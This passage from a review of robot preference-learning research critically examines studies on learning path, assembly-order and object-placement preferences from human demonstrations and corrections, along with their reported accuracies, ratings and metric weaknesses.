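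The robot uses the same update rule as for pushes, but compares its plan with a complete demonstration. It has features for height above the table, distance from the obstacle, which side of the obstacle it passes, and speed. It learns the path and the speed separately because, with a combined reward, it would collect more reward by moving slowly through a high-scoring region, even if the person never wanted it to slow down. A reward for speed can also make the robot take a longer path.

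Participants guided the arm by hand in one scene, and the robot then planned movements for two other scenes with different starting points, goals or obstacle positions. Most were satisfied without giving another demonstration. On average, participants interacted with the robot for 16.5 seconds before they were satisfied. They rated the first movement in each scene highly for how well it completed the task and reflected their preferences about path and motion.

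These ratings are hard to interpret because participants had no other robot for comparison. Many of them might have been pleased with any robot that took a short, safe path. Their choice of preferences was also not entirely free, because the researchers had explained beforehand which ones the robot could learn. Someone who cared about something else, such as how the tomatoes were tilted, had little reason to bring it up.

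A second experiment did include comparisons, but with assigned preferences. The same people demonstrated how to pass on the near side of the obstacle, stay far from it and keep high above the table. How high and how far was up to them. The researchers compared the robot's path with the average of each person's own demonstrations in that scene, and did the same for two decoy paths that each ignored one of the three preferences. They report errors relative to the distance between start and goal. Multiplying by that distance gives the errors in centimeters:

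| Scene | Start to goal | Learned path, relative error | Learned path | First decoy | Second decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 cm | 0.14 | 15 cm | 26 cm | 29 cm |
| 2 | 74 cm | 0.20 | 15 cm | 19 cm | 29 cm |
| 3 | 88 cm | 0.17 | 15 cm | 26 cm | 20 cm |

Avaei and colleagues conclude that the method seems to work better when the start and goal are far apart, but the average error in centimeters is the same in every scene. Half of the participants had taught the robot in the first scene and half in the third, so only the second scene was new to the robot for all participants. The similar error in that scene is the best evidence that the preferences carried over to a new scene.

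Participants rated the learned paths clearly higher than the decoys, so an average error of 15 centimeters didn't stop them from recognizing what they had taught. An error that size could still matter on a crowded table. The paper also compared its method with two others, but it used one recorded demonstration and nine simulated changes to the scene, and no participants judged the results.

### Predicting a long assembly from a short one

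Researchers can count how often a robot's predictions are wrong, whereas ratings measure whether people accept what the robot does. In *Transfer Learning of Human Preferences for Proactive Robot Assistance in Assembly Tasks*, Nemlekar, Dhanaraj and colleagues (2023) had a robot fetch parts while a person built a model airplane. To fetch the right part early, the robot had to predict what the person would do next.

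People prefer to do such work in different orders. Some leave the tiring steps until the end, and others keep using the same part for as long as they can. An earlier study by the same group, *Towards Transferring Human Preferences from Canonical to Actual Assembly Tasks* (2021), found that preferences learned in a short task predict actions in a longer one better than random weights do. The newer system has each person complete a short task once and infers how much weight they give to physical effort, mental effort, keeping the same tool and keeping the same part. It uses these weights to predict the person's actions in the airplane assembly and adjusts the weights after every wrong prediction.

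Eighteen graduate students built the airplane with this robot and with one that waited for instructions. The predictive robot reduced the time they spent waiting by about 5 percent (p < 0.001) but did not significantly reduce the total time. Fourteen of the 18 preferred it. Using the recorded assemblies, the researchers then compared three ways of predicting each next step:

| Starting weights | Updated during the assembly? | Correct predictions |
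|---|---|---|
| From the short task | Yes | 81.8 percent |
| Random | Yes | 79.2 percent |
| From the short task | No | 76.9 percent |

The full system was significantly better than either alternative (p = 0.048 and p = 0.015). But for a robot that kept learning, the short task improved accuracy by only 2.6 percentage points. A robot that learned from the short task without further updates predicted slightly worse than one that started with random weights and updated them, though the researchers don't report whether that difference was significant. The rules of assembly also limit what a person can do next, so a robot can make some correct predictions without knowing the person's preferences.

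The participants' preferences were only partly their own, because the researchers asked them to plan the order they preferred with the aim of finishing as quickly as possible. Someone who kept using the same part may have liked working that way or may have thought it was fastest. The difference hardly matters when the robot is fetching parts, but it would matter if the robot used the weights in a task where nobody was in a hurry. The predictive robot also highlighted its guess on a screen, which may have nudged people to follow it, although they had planned their sequence beforehand.

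Adding a missing feature helped more. In a follow-up with ten people, the researchers removed "keeping the same part" from the robot's features and changed the rules so that more people would care about that feature. When its prediction was far off, one version of the robot showed a list of possible features and asked which one mattered. This version predicted 84 percent of actions correctly, compared with 71 percent for the version that couldn't ask (p = 0.006). The researchers had put the missing feature on the list, so people only had to recognize it.

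In simulation, Nemlekar and colleagues also reversed people's preferences between the two tasks, which they could not do with real participants. The weights from the short task were then not significantly better than random ones, and updating them raised accuracy from 62 to 69 percent.

A short task can only help if people with different preferences do it differently. In *Selecting Source Tasks for Transfer Learning of Human Preferences*, Nemlekar, Sivagnanadasan and colleagues (2024) choose short tasks automatically, scoring each by how well the weights inferred from it would reproduce people's actions in the long task. For each possible person, they find all the sets of weights that fit that person's behavior in the short task and calculate what share of them would also reproduce the person's behavior in the long one. The score is the average share over all possible people.

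Nineteen students then built a larger model airplane with 17 steps. Weights learned from a short task with a score of 0.47 predicted 81 percent of their actions, compared with 75 percent for weights learned from a task with a score of 0.15 (p = 0.020). In the higher-scoring task, some steps used the same tool on different parts, so the robot could learn whether someone preferred to keep the same tool or the same part. In the lower-scoring task, steps that shared a tool always shared a part too, so no number of demonstrations could have separated the two preferences.

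An online assembly game with 22 people gave much lower accuracy. Weights learned from the most informative short task predicted 42 percent of actions, compared with 36 percent for weights from the least informative one (p = 0.048). Everyone had to follow the same order in the least informative task, so it revealed nothing about their preferences. Learning a person's preferences therefore added only six percentage points. According to the researchers, many participants changed their preferences between tasks, which a reward learned in the first task can't predict.

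### Robots that store a rule or a movement

Two projects from 2026 are closer to household use, but neither infers a reward. In *Pack It My Way*, Kotapati, Gao and Lin (2026) had 12 people correct where a robot arm placed an object in a container. Participants either spoke a short command to a voice agent or gave directions to a human expert who steered the arm remotely. The robot stored the correction as a direction and distance from another object. The researchers then rearranged the other objects, and the robot applied the stored rule to their new positions. It grasped and moved objects the same way throughout, so it didn't learn a new policy either.

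The researchers scored each placement from 0 to 1 with a formula for each task. For grouping related objects, the score was

1 − (distance to related object) / (distance to related object + distance to unrelated object)

After the rearrangement, grouping scores fell significantly with the voice agent (p < 0.05) but did not change significantly with the human expert. A rule such as "three centimeters to the right of object 2" can put the object close to an unrelated one once the container is rearranged. If the object is 5 centimeters from its related object and 15 from the unrelated one, the score is 0.75. If the unrelated object moves to within 5 centimeters, the score falls to 0.5, even though the robot has followed the rule exactly. With a reward for placing the object near the related one and away from the unrelated one, the robot could have chosen a different side.

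The scores are a poor measure of what participants wanted. In the compactness task, people could ask for tight or loose packing, but the formula scored both by the area of the triangle formed by the three objects. Three objects in a straight line get a perfect score however far apart they are. The increase in compactness scores after the rearrangement is therefore weak evidence that the robot had inferred what participants wanted. In the other two tasks, the researchers had already told participants to protect a fragile object or to group related ones, so participants chose only the details. Participants also rated their satisfaction with what the robot had learned, and the voice agent was rated higher in the protection task (p < 0.01), but the ratings did not differ significantly in the other two.

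The preferences used to test household robots often come from the developers. For *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026), a benchmark for personalized robots, 15 people rated how plausible selected preferences were in a home. They could find a preference plausible without having it themselves. The benchmark's developers say that the ratings don't replace studies with real robots or over longer periods.

*Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned study, with no results yet, that would give people much more freedom. The researchers will recruit people who care for older adults, either professionally or as family or friends, and who have no background in robotics or computer science. Over three visits to a research house at Georgia Tech, participants will teach a pair of robot arms by guiding them. On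 the first visit, they will watch videos of how an expert divides a task into skills. On the second, they will get feedback from a language model, from the real robot replaying what it learned, and from a virtual robot shown in augmented reality. On the third, they will invent their own tasks. A comparison group will skip the first visit.

The arms will learn *probabilistic motion primitives*, which describe a typical movement and how much it varies, and will adapt the movement when objects move. These primitives give the robot a policy but no reward weights that it could reuse in a different task. The researchers will measure how much of each task the robot completes and how accurately participants predict its performance. They also plan to release the recorded movements, audio, video and positions of all the objects, so other researchers could try to infer rewards from them. To check the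 inferred rewards, those researchers would need to consult the caregivers again, or at least hold out some of the tasks each caregiver taught.
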